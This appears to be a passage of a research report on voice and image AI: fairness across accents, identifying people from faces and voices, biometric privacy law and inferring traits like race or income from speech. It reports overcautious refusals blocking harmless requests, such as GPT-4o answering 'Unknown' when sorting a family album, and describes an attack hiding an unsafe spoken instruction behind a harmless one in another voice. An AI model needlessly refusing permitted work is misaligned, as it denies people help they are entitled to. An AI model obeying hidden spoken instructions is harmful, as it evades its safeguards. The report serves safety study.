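where s and s′ differ only in something that should not affect the answer, such as the speaker's accent when they ask for a train time. Invariance across modalities implies this, because both sides would equal f_text(c). The reverse does not hold. A model could decline to name any speaker, whatever their voice, and give text users a different explanation. It would treat all speakers alike while failing to match its behaviour in text.

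Answers to questions about the voice itself should differ between speakers, since one may be Scottish and another Nigerian. Equal treatment here means the model is equally accurate and equally willing to answer for both.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices so that its performance and behaviour would stay the same across users. To test this, OpenAI kept the assistant's voice fixed and used synthetic speech to ask the same questions in different user voices. One set of user voices had three official system voices, and the other had 27 English voice samples from speakers of both sexes from a wide range of countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with the 27 voices, and its safety behaviour did not vary across voices overall.

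This evidence is encouraging but limited. The samples were all in English, and an average over 27 voices could hide poor results for one or two accents. The questions also had answers that did not depend on the speaker. The promotion question was more subjective, and He and colleagues found a bias towards men in some versions.

Aloufi and colleagues varied voices more systematically. They produced each prompt in 48 versions, varying the accent, emotion and intensity and balancing male and female voices. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4 kept a neutral, professional tone when the prompts were harmless. With unsafe prompts, the severity of their responses differed between accents, which a test using only harmless prompts would have missed. The largest gaps were between African accents and English or American ones for Phi-4, and between Indian accents and American or Australian ones for Qwen2-Audio.

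Comparisons between candidates are harder for models. Wang and colleagues presented pairs of people with identical qualifications or circumstances and counted how often a model stayed neutral. On questions involving stereotypes about crime, Gemini-3-Pro stayed neutral in 97% of English cases when the text stated the demographic difference, but in only 28% when the difference was audible. The format exaggerated the bias somewhat, because the prompt offered no explicit neutral option. Adding one raised the average rate of neutral answers to audible differences from 2.8% to only 14.3% across the models checked.

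A cascade does not guarantee equal treatment either. It removes the accent from the language model's input, but the speech recognition program may transcribe some accents less accurately. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips when more than 5% of the words were transcribed wrongly. This removed 9.2% of clips with African English accents and 6.8% of those with Indian English accents, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the Chinese varieties. Some of these errors may have come from the synthetic speech. But if speech recognition is less accurate for some accents, the language model will more often answer questions that speakers with those accents did not ask.

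Equal treatment also has to allow for cases like the child with the drill, where the speaker's age is relevant to the request. Age is irrelevant to a question about spelling, and the speaker's sex is irrelevant to both requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares how often Qwen2.5-Omni gives unsafe answers to 290 paired test items spoken in voices of different apparent ages and sexes. A difference in those rates can reflect appropriate caution or unfair discrimination, depending on the characteristic, so someone has to decide which characteristics should count for which requests.

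### One principle with different behaviour

A compromise is to keep one principle for every modality and let the behaviour vary with the evidence. For example, the principle could be that a model should not state conclusions about a person that its input cannot support. The model would then decline to guess the stranger's accent from their words alone, but could say that the speaker sounds Scottish if it had the recording. It would decline to say how intelligent the stranger is in either case. OpenAI's rules on ungrounded inference follow this pattern. They cover the question "What job does she have?" when the input is a photograph, and questions about a speaker's intelligence when the input is a recording.

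The compromise explains why different behaviour need not be inconsistent, and it means developers don't need a new ethical theory for each input format. But a voice can be very good evidence of who is speaking, so deciding whether a model should name a speaker requires a second principle, about privacy. Developers also don't always apply the evidence principle in the same way. OpenAI had GPT-4V refuse questions about age and race in photographs, even though a photograph often gives some evidence of age. It later let GPT-4o answer questions about accents.

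The written notes in VoxSafeBench suggest a more exact version of the compromise:

f(c, s) = f_text(c + d(s))

Here d(s) is a short written note of what the model is allowed to use from the signal. For the child with the drill, the note is "The speaker is a child". The note is empty for a request to name the stranger, so the transcript rule applies. For a question about accent, it might be "probably Scottish". The developer can then reuse what the model has learned from text about children, privacy and hedging. When Wang and colleagues gave such notes to three text models and took the safest result for each kind of cue, between 89% and 100% of responses were appropriate.

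But this brings back the separate rulebook, because someone has to decide what goes into the note for each kind of cue and request, and those decisions are the policy on voices. The note also leaves the voice of the reply unspecified, and it helps only if the model knows how to use it, which Gemini-3-Pro mostly did not in the case of anger. Critics whom He and colleagues anticipate would still prefer the single approach of training models to follow safety policies and refuse inappropriate requests in any modality. That is a reasonable way to enforce rules, but the developer must first write the rules about voices and faces.

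### Why tests converted from text miss these harms

Most of the evidence that safety carries over from text to speech comes from tests in which a speech synthesis program reads an existing text prompt aloud, the model replies, and a classifier scores the words of the reply. OpenAI used this method for the 0.93 result.

The procedure removes evidence of audio-specific harms from both the input and the output. The prompts were originally for text models, so none of them is about a voice, and the synthetic speaker's voice is irrelevant to the requests. Transcribing the reply then discards the model's own voice. A model that names every stranger from a recording, explains power tools to children and answers in a copy of the user's voice could still score 0.93 on the converted test, the same as GPT-4o, if it refuses to explain bombs.

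OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic prompts may not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real conversations, and that transcripts omit sound effects and any unexpected voice in the output. During testing, it also saw anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o's safeguards less reliable, even for the kinds of content the converted tests cover.

Background speech can also carry an attack. Wang and colleagues hid an unsafe instruction behind a harmless one spoken at the same time by another voice. For most models, more than 60% of the unsafe responses to this mixture involved a hidden instruction that the model had handled safely on its own. A tester who reads one prompt at a time in a clear voice would miss these failures.

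A spoken prompt tests for a voice-specific harm only if the voice affects what the right answer is. It therefore matters whether a test changes the voice while keeping the words fixed, and whether it includes questions about the voice. This applies both to Wang and colleagues' benchmark and to OpenAI's 2026 safety tests of GPT-Live, which also used spoken prompts. Wang and colleagues released the voice-dependent parts of their benchmark only as audio because a text version would erase the cue. Whether the speech is synthetic seems to matter less, because when they repeated several of their tests with human recordings of the same scripts, average scores on the safety and privacy measures changed by no more than about three points.

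Text tests converted into images have a similar limitation. A screenshot of a forbidden question can test whether the model applies its text rules to writing in an image, but it contains no face, so it can't test whether the model recognises people. OpenAI therefore needed separate tests with photographs of people.

Testers also have to evaluate the sound of a model's replies to find out whether it has copied someone's voice, or soothed, flattered or frightened a user through its tone. Even VoxSafeBench does not do this, because it uses a text model to judge the answers.

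## Identifying people from faces and voices

If a user uploads a stranger's photograph and asks "Who is this?", the model may give a name because it recognises the face or because it reads a name badge. The user could also add a second photograph, captioned "Maria Lopez", and ask whether both show the same person. All three methods can reveal the stranger's name, but they rely on different abilities, and a developer can restrict one without restricting the others.

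### Naming, matching and reading a badge

Dedicated face recognition software uses a neural network to turn a photograph x into an embedding e(x). Its training places pictures of the same person close together. To check whether two photographs show the same person, which researchers call verification, the software computes a similarity score s and accepts the match if the score reaches a threshold τ:

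s(e(x), e(y)) ≥ τ

In what researchers call identification, the software names a person by comparing x with a gallery of N labelled photographs. It returns the name on the closest one if its score reaches τ. Identification is therefore verification repeated N times. A user who suspects that the stranger is Maria Lopez needs only one comparison (N = 1), so a model that refuses to name anyone but compares any two pictures can still confirm a name. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse both kinds of request.

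Larger galleries produce more mistakes. If the software wrongly accepts a fraction f of the pairs that show different people, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N strangers is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f = 0.1% and N = 1,000, this comes to 63%.

A model can read a name badge without comparing faces. The stranger in the picture is no better off being named from a badge than from their face, but the model adds little by reading the badge because anyone who sees the picture can do the same, whereas hardly anyone could identify the stranger from the face alone.

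A scene can also identify someone through less obvious clues than a badge. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao et al., 2026) tested 36 multimodal models on edited versions of famous photographs, including 132 in which a synthetic face replaced a public figure's. When asked who was in the picture, six models named the original person at least half the time, and the highest rate was 72.7%. The face was no longer there, so the name must have come from the rest of the scene and the model's memory of the original. One model, Kimi-K3, could tell the replacement face from the original in 55 of 119 cases when it saw the faces alone. In 63.6% of those 55 cases, it still judged the full edited photograph authentic.

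A model can sometimes identify the person in a famous photograph by remembering the photograph, so a face recognition test that uses famous photographs will count some answers that did not depend on the face. For the same reason, hiding the faces in a well-known picture is less effective than one might expect. A model can't identify a stranger this way, because it has no famous photograph of them to remember.

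Models can name some people from the face alone. When Bao and colleagues inserted public figures into scenes where they did not belong, they chose only people Kimi-K3 could name from a portrait without any surrounding scene. But when shown the full picture, Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the inserted person or the factual contradiction in only 27.5% of cases, and no other model reached 10%. The three strongest models still correctly answered at least 80% of written questions about whether the person could have been present, and the researchers suspect that the models did not recognise the inserted faces. However, the prompt asked only whether the picture was authentic, so some models may have recognised people without mentioning them.

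### How a general model comes to know a face

A general model learns to recognise people from training data that contains pictures of them next to their names. The more often a face and a name occur together, the more likely the model is to connect them. Face-search engines such as Clearview AI and PimEyes instead compare an uploaded photograph with a database, where a single matching picture may be enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* described this difference in 2023, reporting that GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online.

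Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, measured the effect of exposure. They tested CLIP, which uses separate encoders for images and text and places matching pictures and phrases close together. They encoded phrases such as "a photo of [name]" for 500 celebrities, then looked for the name closest to each face. CLIP chose the correct name for 88.7% of photographs, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Two similar models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP, scored 70.1% and 47.0%.

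The researchers then tested CLIP on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of pictures from the web, using the number of pictures of each person as a rough measure of how often that person appears online. CLIP named 16.0% of the people with one picture, 39.4% of those with four to ten, and 87.1% of those with more than 50. CLIP was choosing from a list that included the right name, and someone with one picture in the collection may have had many elsewhere, so the 16.0% figure does not mean that CLIP could name one private person in six.

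Conversational models vary a great deal in how well they recognise faces. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, a Chinese open model, named Barack Obama and Donald Trump from all four pictures of each, but Cristiano Ronaldo from only one of four. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) found that another open model, LLaVA-NeXT, named five of nine Western celebrities, including Steve Jobs, but failed to recognise the Asian ones, such as the Korean singer IU. These samples are tiny, but the pattern is consistent with training data that contains more pictures of Western celebrities.

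A model that gives a wrong name or no name may still be able to identify the person. In the same tests, GPT-4o described celebrities' appearance without naming them, and OpenAI had trained its models to refuse requests to identify people. An outside tester who sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether the model refused or did not recognize the person.

Verification requires the model to compare two faces, which it need not have seen before. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) gave open models pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so guessing would score 50%, and several models scored no higher. The best of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% across six tests, compared with 97.3% for a dedicated face recognition network. The gap was widest for photographs taken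 up to 30 years apart, where Qwen2-VL-7B scored 66.0% and the dedicated network scored 98.3%.

Qwen2-VL-7B was also less accurate for some groups of people. On a dataset that sorts faces into four groups, it scored 76.7% on the Caucasian pairs and 60.4% on the African pairs, while the dedicated network scored 99.3% and 98.3%. The datasets' licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models, and newer open models have since appeared, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

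### Search tools and smart glasses

A model with search tools could identify a stranger in a photograph even if it doesn't recognize their face. It could read a company logo on the stranger's bag, find that company's staff page, and compare the photograph with the portraits there. Its weakness at comparing faces matters less when the logo has narrowed the candidates to a few people.

On the easiest of Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's tests, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 93.3% and the dedicated network 99.8%. If each made errors equally often on matching and non-matching pairs, the formula for false matches gives Qwen roughly a 50% chance of at least one false match among ten strangers, and the network about 2%. Among 1,000 strangers, Qwen would produce about 67 false matches, too many to identify anyone. A model that can pass the ten candidates to dedicated software avoids most of the false matches among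 them.

Developers have sometimes restricted face identification in their assistants but left it available through search tools. In 2023, according to The Decoder, Microsoft's Bing Chat told users that it would blur an uploaded face for privacy, then recommended ways to find the person through Google Images, social media or a reverse-image search. Google's Bard refused to comment on pictures of people, but Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, correctly identified Sam Altman in a picture.

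Users can also teach a model who someone is. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes an attacker who collects private photographs of a person and uses them to train a model further (fine-tuning). The paper introduces a dataset for testing whether the model can then identify the people in such photographs and what they are connected with. The dataset covers seven everyday scenarios, each with ten people and about 25 pictures per person, a number that an attacker with access to a family's shared album could easily collect.

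A general model can put names to faceprints from other systems. A faceprint is an embedding that represents one person's face, and it normally reveals no name without a labelled gallery. Rubab and colleagues used photographs of 350 celebrities to calculate a single linear transformation from a face recognition system's embeddings to CLIP's. When they applied it to the faceprints of 150 other celebrities, CLIP ranked the correct name first among all 500 names for 63.0% of photographs and in the top ten for 92.0%. Someone who stole the faceprints from an office entry system could therefore try to name well-known visitors without the visitor list. The method works only for people whose faces CLIP already associates with their names.

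Smart glasses increase the risk that strangers will be identified, because the wearer can photograph them without holding up a phone. In June 2026, WIRED found inactive code for a feature called NameTag in the companion app for Meta's glasses. Horne (2026) writes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had reportedly added core components as early as January. According to Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, the software would turn a face seen by the camera into a faceprint and compare it with faceprints downloaded from Meta's servers to the wearer's phone.

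NameTag would thus search a gallery instead of relying on what a general model has memorised, and its effect on strangers would depend on who was in the gallery. Meta employees reportedly said it could recognise people from the wearer's connections on Meta's platforms or from public Instagram accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). NameTag would mostly remind wearers of people they had already met if it searched their connections, but it would let them name many strangers if it searched public accounts.

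PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* (2026) reports that Meta has since removed NameTag from the app. Meta says it has shipped nothing to consumers, has made no final decision and is "not building a universal face database". That last statement would still be true if each wearer's phone held a separate gallery of faces.

Bystanders may have no warning of this. Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters* reports that the recording light on newer versions of the glasses stays off when the wearer asks the AI about something in view, such as a landmark. Meta says it does not currently use facial recognition in these features. The company sold seven million pairs of glasses in 2025.

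### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4V

OpenAI had evidence that users would ask GPT-4V to identify people. It gave more than a thousand software developers early access and sampled their prompts in July and August 2023. Requests for a general explanation or description of a picture, including "who is this?", made up 20% of the sample.

The company then tested whether GPT-4V would identify people in several groups:

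- celebrities, from two public collections of photographs;
- politicians, from a dataset of members of the US Congress;
- semi-private and private individuals, for whom OpenAI used pictures of its employees.

OpenAI reported that, after training, it could steer the model to refuse these requests more than 98% of the time and reduce its accuracy to 0%.

The 0% measures the model's behaviour, not its ability. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 20%. A model that refuses almost every question scores close to zero however many faces it can recognise. The figure still indicates that the few answers the model gave despite its refusal training did not contain correct names.

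OpenAI gives one refusal rate for all the groups, although naming a private individual reveals much more, and so does more harm, than naming a senator. The employees were also an imperfect substitute for the public. They work for a well-known technology company and probably have more photographs online than most people, which makes them a harder test.

Broad refusals also block requests that seem harmless. In *MMPB* (2025), a test of models that adapt to individual users, GPT-4o replied "Unknown" when asked whether a person appeared in a picture, even after the user had supplied a labelled photograph of that person. This would frustrate someone sorting a family album. The paper includes an explanation by GPT-4o that attributes the answer to safety policy, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

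### Whether to make an exception for public figures

OpenAI left open whether a model should identify public figures such as the mathematician Alan Turing from their pictures. Turing died in 1954, and his portrait appears beside his name in many books. Refusing to name him does little for his privacy and prevents a student from finding out who is in an old photograph. Naming politicians similarly helps people who read the news, especially when a picture has no caption.

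The exposure results strengthen this argument. General models mainly recognize people with many photographs online, so an exception for public figures would cover much of this ability. Users can also identify most of these people with a reverse-image search, which further reduces the protection a refusal offers.

But someone has to decide who counts as a public figure. In *Person identification evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user saw no need for GPT-4V to refuse to recognise prominent people, particularly those who had died. Another agreed that the rule was restrictive but asked which people would be exempt and who would decide. The second user thought banning all identification was the simplest way to keep the models safe.

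The number of photographs of a person online is a poor substitute for deciding whether a model should identify them. Crime victims, the children of celebrities and people whose embarrassing moment became a meme may all have widely shared pictures, but few of them chose to be public. Coverage also varies between countries, so a model might fail to identify a famous Korean singer only because its training data included too few pictures of her.

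The setting also matters. Naming a senator in a photograph of them leaving an addiction clinic reveals something about their health, while naming the same senator in a photograph of a speech does not. OpenAI similarly lists obscure voice recordings of public people among the privacy risks.

An exception would also lead to mistakes about people who are not famous. To decide whether it applies, the model has to compare every face with those it knows, and some private people will resemble a celebrity. A stricter threshold for naming people reduces these mistakes but makes the model miss more celebrities. Rubab and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing CLIP on people who were on a list of celebrities and people who were not. When they set the threshold so that 1% of the unlisted people received a name, CLIP correctly named 55.5% of the listed ones. Allowing 10% raised this to 83.7%. The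 unlisted people were celebrities too, so the error rate for ordinary users' photographs could be higher or lower.

Naming someone wrongly can do more damage than not naming them. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, warned in 2023 that a model might correctly recognise someone as a chief executive and then give the wrong name. An exception would be more defensible if it relied on facts that a developer can check, such as whether someone holds national office or died decades ago, rather than on how well the model knows a face. Even then, the model would need to hedge its answer and consider what else the picture reveals.

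### Blind users' case for naming people

Blind users want names for a different reason. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people, began testing Be My AI in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users. Testers asked about faces, including those of people they met and people in social media posts. OpenAI planned to allow only descriptions without names, but it hoped to find a way "someday" for blind people to identify others as sighted people do.

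Equal access is a strong argument for describing faces, but how far it supports naming people depends on whom the user wants to name. Sighted people recognise their friends, relatives, colleagues and some celebrities, but they cannot name a stranger on a railway platform. A tool that told a blind woman "your brother is by the door" would give her what her sighted friends already have, but a tool that named everyone on the platform would give her much more.

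A system for recognising acquaintances would need only a small gallery of labelled photographs, which the user could build with each person's consent. General models are not well suited to this, because GPT-4V refused to match faces and the open models that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested made frequent mistakes. Dedicated software on the user's phone would be more accurate and could avoid sending pictures to a company's servers.

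The same software would still have to scan everyone in view to find the user's acquaintances. It could discard the embeddings of strangers immediately, which would reduce the harm to their privacy, but they would still not have consented to the scan. Misuse by people who are not blind is a more difficult problem. A stalker could load photographs of a former partner into the gallery, and a developer cannot easily check whether the user is blind or whether the former partner agreed. The developer could require each person to enrol with a live scan of their face, which would stop most of these cases but would also exclude relatives who live far away or have died.

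Errors are especially risky for blind users, who may be unable to check the answer. One Be My AI tester reported that the tool "very confidently" listed a menu item that did not exist. If a tool misidentified a person with the same confidence, the user could end up discussing private matters with a stranger. Be My Eyes lets users call a human volunteer instead, who can describe someone at the door and may notice a mistake by the AI.

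### Naming a speaker

OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o allows the model to name Abraham Lincoln as the source of a famous quotation, but not to name a speaker from their voice. If a celebrity says a random sentence, the model should refuse to name them.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o both on requests that it should refuse and on requests that it should answer, such as those about famous quotations. The share of correct responses rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the released one on the first kind, and from 0.70 to 0.83 on the second. Simply refusing more often would have lowered the second share, so the training taught GPT-4o something about the difference between the two kinds. OpenAI evidently accepted that the model would still mishandle 17% of the requests that it should answer in return for fewer privacy failures.

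Outside the company, He and colleagues tested the same ability with transcript-filtered clips of 12 public figures. The clips came from YouTube videos that premiered after the summer of 2024, later than GPT-4o's training data, so the model could not have memorised them. For each speaker, the researchers counted how often GPT-4o refused and how often its attempted answers were correct.

| Speaker | Known as | Correct when it answered | Refused |
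|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Politician | 100.0% | 16.1% |
| Kamala Harris | Politician | 72.1% | 6.9% |
| Grant Sanderson | YouTuber | 70.1% | 7.4% |
| Barack Obama | Politician | 64.4% | 2.2% |
| Vandana Shiva | Activist | 52.7% | 1.5% |
| Samuel Jackson | Actor | 49.2% | 2.4% |
| Andrew Ng | AI researcher | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| Billie Eilish | Singer | 42.6% | 10.5% |
| Nikki Glaser | Comedian | 40.7% | 6.9% |
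| Fei-Fei Li | AI researcher | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Jimmy Donaldson | YouTuber | 31.8% | 2.3% |
| Ocean Vuong | Poet | 11.5% | 6.5% |

Under these conditions, GPT-4o refused at most 16.1% of any speaker's clips, although it had behaved correctly on 98% of the requests that OpenAI thought it should refuse.

Fame alone does not explain the order of the table. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, ranks above Obama, and Donaldson (MrBeast) is second from last despite his large audience. Sanderson usually narrates alone, while Donaldson's videos are full of other people and noise. A model may learn a voice more easily from long, clear recordings labeled with the speaker's name, although the experiment did not test this.

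Some of the accuracy could also come from the recordings. Each YouTube channel may have its own microphone and room acoustics, which could identify a speaker even when the words do not. Trump's perfect score also does not show how often GPT-4o attributed other people's clips to him. Still, the results are not easy to dismiss, because GPT-4o had no list of names to choose from and was right in roughly half or more of its answers for each of six speakers.

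The experiment did not include private people. He and his colleagues worry that anyone who often talks to such systems could become identifiable without consenting. For a general model to learn a private user's voice, a developer would normally have to train it on that user's recordings together with a name or account. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping users' recordings out of training or by first removing what makes the voices distinctive. Videos and podcasts that other people have posted with speakers' names are harder to control.

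For newer models, there is less evidence about identifying speakers than about identifying faces. He and colleagues found that many open audio benchmarks reward models for identifying a speaker's gender, age or emotion and often leave out safety tests. VoxSafeBench (2026) tests refusals, but its results on voice clips concern personal attributes. He and colleagues released 30 clips of each speaker that GPT-4o had named correctly, so that other researchers can test later models on them. Because they chose clips on which GPT-4o succeeded, a later model's score would not fairly estimate its accuracy on ordinary speech.

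### How biometric privacy laws apply

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to obtain informed written consent before it collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue over violations and claim damages in amounts set by the law. According to He and colleagues, plaintiffs file hundreds of these cases a year, and many concern facial recognition.

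Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a person, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification. The request "Describe this photograph" therefore seems easier to justify under Article 9 than "Who is this?", even if the same encoder processes the picture for both. A company's purpose may be a weaker defence under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, because the duty to obtain consent begins with collection.

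Both laws apply fairly clearly to a conventional gallery, where a company stores a faceprint beside each customer's name, because the company has measured people's faces in order to recognise them. If Meta released NameTag in the form that WIRED described, it would raise familiar questions about whose faceprints the phone contained and whether those people had agreed.

The legal status of the embeddings a general model computes from a picture is less clear. The encoder produces them for cats and landmarks as well as for people, and the developer may delete them within seconds. But Rubab and colleagues' results show that such embeddings can contain enough information to name a person, and a court could reasonably give that more weight than the encoder's purpose.

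### Whether a model's weights contain faceprints

The hardest legal question is whether a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, can contain voiceprints in the sense of the Illinois law. If GPT-4o can name Kamala Harris from a new recording without searching the internet, its weights must contain information about her voice. He et al. argue that a model with this ability may store such voiceprints.

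A developer could reply that the model holds no separate record of Harris's voiceprint to retrieve, correct or delete, because the information is spread across weights that also help the model process other voices. According to He and colleagues, it is unclear whether a model's internal representations count as voiceprints, what "collection" means when a company trains on huge quantities of data, and whether the ability to identify someone proves that a voiceprint is stored.

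A lawsuit against Meta may force a court to address the question for faces. In September 2026 two families, one in Illinois and one in California, filed *Alvarez et al. v. Meta Platforms* as a proposed class action. They allege that Meta used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to create faceprints for NameTag. They also claim that training the image generators Emu and Muse Image on such photographs encoded people's facial characteristics in the models' parameters. Meta calls the case meritless, and Biometric Update reported that the company had not yet filed a substantive response.

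Research on image generators suggests that the answer could differ from person to person. *NAMESAKES* (2026) pairs the names of 1,269 public figures on Wikipedia with similarly spelled fictitious names to test whether a model treats the two differently. For the least famous tenth of the names, the models' results for real and fictitious names were almost indistinguishable, with scores between 0.41 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

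Private people are usually less famous than people with Wikipedia pages, so a court might conclude that a model contains a president's face but not an ordinary Instagram user's. The plaintiffs in *Alvarez* could still win. Even if a model fails to draw someone's face from their name, its weights may contain some trace of it. The consent requirement could also apply to Meta's use of the photographs during training, regardless of what the finished model retains.

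If weights do contain faceprints or voiceprints, compliance would be difficult. He and colleagues note that techniques for making a model forget often leave the underlying data in place, so a company might have to retrain the model to remove one person. Courts may hesitate to demand this. They cite *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), which Meta won, and say the court stressed that the Illinois law should not impose "extraordinary burdens on businesses", such as seeking consent from everyone who appears in any uploaded photograph. They suggest suits over audio models could end the same way. A developer that removes names or distinctive vocal features from its data before training would have much less to remove afterwards.

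## Inferring personal traits from a voice or a face

A user who cannot get a stranger's name from a model may still ask about the stranger's age, country of origin, intelligence or wealth. A voice or face gives good evidence for some of these traits and almost none for others, but a model can state all of them with equal confidence. A model may also act on a guess without stating it, for instance by recommending one job applicant over another because of how the two sound.

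### OpenAI's two categories

OpenAI's GPT-4o system card divides inferences about a speaker's traits into two categories. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that the audio alone could not establish, such as the speaker's race, occupation or socioeconomic status, religious beliefs, political attributes, personality, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference or criminal history. Sensitive trait attribution means stating a trait that the audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality.

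OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, such as "how intelligent is this speaker?", and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits. If a user asks about an accent, the model should say something like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." The hedge limits the claim to how the speaker sounds, since people can pick up an accent in a country they don't come from.

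The share of correct responses rose from 0.60 in an early version of GPT-4o to 0.84 in the released one. This figure covers both categories, so the remaining 16% could be guesses about people's intelligence, needless refusals to discuss an accent, or a mixture. The guesses would be more harmful because they could insult someone or lose them a job, while needless refusals mostly inconvenience language learners.

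A year earlier, OpenAI had been stricter with photographs. GPT-4V refused to identify sensitive traits, such as age and race, or to make ungrounded inferences, such as answering "who is more dangerous?" In internal tests, it refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences, but this figure does not measure how many reasonable questions it also refused. OpenAI wanted the refusals to be short, but only half were, up from 7.5% before the training.

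OpenAI called its approach to GPT-4V conservative and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk contexts, which may explain why it let GPT-4o discuss accents. It made GPT-4V refuse most requests to identify a person's race, gender or age, on the grounds that even a model that is equally accurate for every group can cause harm. OpenAI had measured how accurately GPT-4V recognised these traits and found similar results for all three, so inability does not explain the refusals.

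### Two meanings of "ungrounded"

"Ungrounded" could mean that the input doesn't contain enough evidence for the conclusion. If T is a trait and s is the recording, s is evidence that the trait has the value t when

P(T = t | s) > P(T = t)

This means that hearing the recording makes the conclusion more likely than it was before. Very weak evidence satisfies this condition, so a developer also needs a threshold for how probable a conclusion must be before the model may state it. Whether a trait meets these requirements depends on the model. If a later model can extract more from the same recording, the trait moves out of the ungrounded category, and the model may start to answer questions that the earlier model refused.

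"Ungrounded" could also mean that the model should not say such things about people, however accurate its inferences become.

Suppose a future model could estimate people's exam results from their voices and was right three times out of four. Under the evidence reading, a developer might have to let the model tell a user how intelligent the stranger on the platform is. Many people would object even if the answer were correct, because it would demean the stranger and encourage employers and landlords to screen callers by voice.

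OpenAI words its definition in terms of evidence, but its examples fit the second meaning better. GPT-4o is allowed to guess a speaker's nationality, even though nationality depends on citizenship and a woman who grew up in Glasgow may hold a Canadian passport. It is not allowed to guess gender identity, although a voice is usually better evidence of that than an accent is of citizenship.

### How well models infer gender, age and race

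The largest recent test of these abilities is *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from VoxSafeBench. It collected 22,064 clips of real speakers, mainly from public lectures, and kept only trait labels that biographies or other records stated explicitly. It tested 13 models on eight traits. When the models received transcripts instead of audio, even the best results were worse than random guessing, so their successes with audio must have come largely from the sound.

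The table compares some of the results with OpenAI's rules. Accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

| Trait | OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o | Average accuracy, nine open models | Best accuracy, any model | GPT-4o-Audio refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Refuse (gender identity) | 92.9% | 96.4% | 63.4% |
| Age | Not listed | 30.5% | 50.3% | 25.9% |
| Accent | Hedged answer | 25.9% | 54.1% | 54.4% |
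| Income | Refuse (socioeconomic status) | 25.9% | 61.2% | 94.2% |

Gender is by far the easiest trait to infer, so under the evidence reading it belongs with accent, and a hedged answer would be appropriate. However, the trait on OpenAI's list is gender identity, which may differ from the gender a voice suggests. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that acoustic cues may reflect the gender listeners perceive instead of the one with which the speaker identifies. "This sounds like a man's voice" describes the sound, whereas "the speaker is a man" could be false and hurtful to a transgender woman, who may hear it often. An accuracy of 93% is weak evidence of how often models get the gender of transgender speakers right.

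Age is harder to classify, and OpenAI's audio rules list it in neither category. The best model in VoxSafeBench answered 76% of direct questions about age correctly, compared with 95% for human listeners. But models are improving, and in Ambilduke and colleagues' tests on synthetic voices, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni recognised 99% of child speakers, up from 85% for Qwen2.5-Omni. A developer who classed age as ungrounded because models guessed it badly would soon have to reconsider.

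In one test, GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring ethnicity from a voice varied widely between groups. He et al. played it ten clips from each of seven ethnic groups, using speakers who had reported their own ethnicity. GPT-4o refused every time when the prompt only asked for the speaker's ethnicity. When the prompts added a scenario and a list of options, it answered about half the time or more for most groups. Its answers were correct 91.3% of the time for Black speakers, 61.5% for White speakers, 40.0% for Hispanic speakers and 7.1% for Asian speakers. They were never correct for Native American, Pacific Islander or Middle Eastern speakers.

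These numbers are small, and a model that tends to answer "Black" could produce the first figure even if it can barely infer race from a voice. Two of the three scenarios concerned someone accused of wrongdoing, which might have encouraged stereotyped guesses. If the differences are real, though, a rule based purely on evidence would let the model state the race of Black speakers but not of Pacific Islanders. Few people would consider that fair, so the rule against stating race needs a reason other than accuracy.

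The permission to discuss accents also weakens the ban on inferring race. If a model says that a caller sounds Nigerian, most listeners will infer the caller's race. Models have difficulty naming accents, however. VoxSafeBench found that the stronger models could tell native from non-native accents in 80.5% to 90% of cases, but this is a choice between two options, and Wang, Lin and colleagues obtained much lower scores when models had to identify the specific accent.

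The income results are the most surprising, because people do not usually expect a voice to reveal a salary. Qwen3-Omni-Flash inferred income correctly 61.2% of the time, and prompting it to reason step by step added 10.8 points. In VoxSafeBench, which reuses HearSay clips, random guessing about income would score 33.3%. However, a lecture recording also captures the acoustics of the hall and the quality of the microphone, which might give clues about the speaker's career. Some high scores may not depend on the audio at all. MERaLiON came second on income with 51.7%, but the researchers found that its answers about such traits closely resembled those it gave to empty audio.

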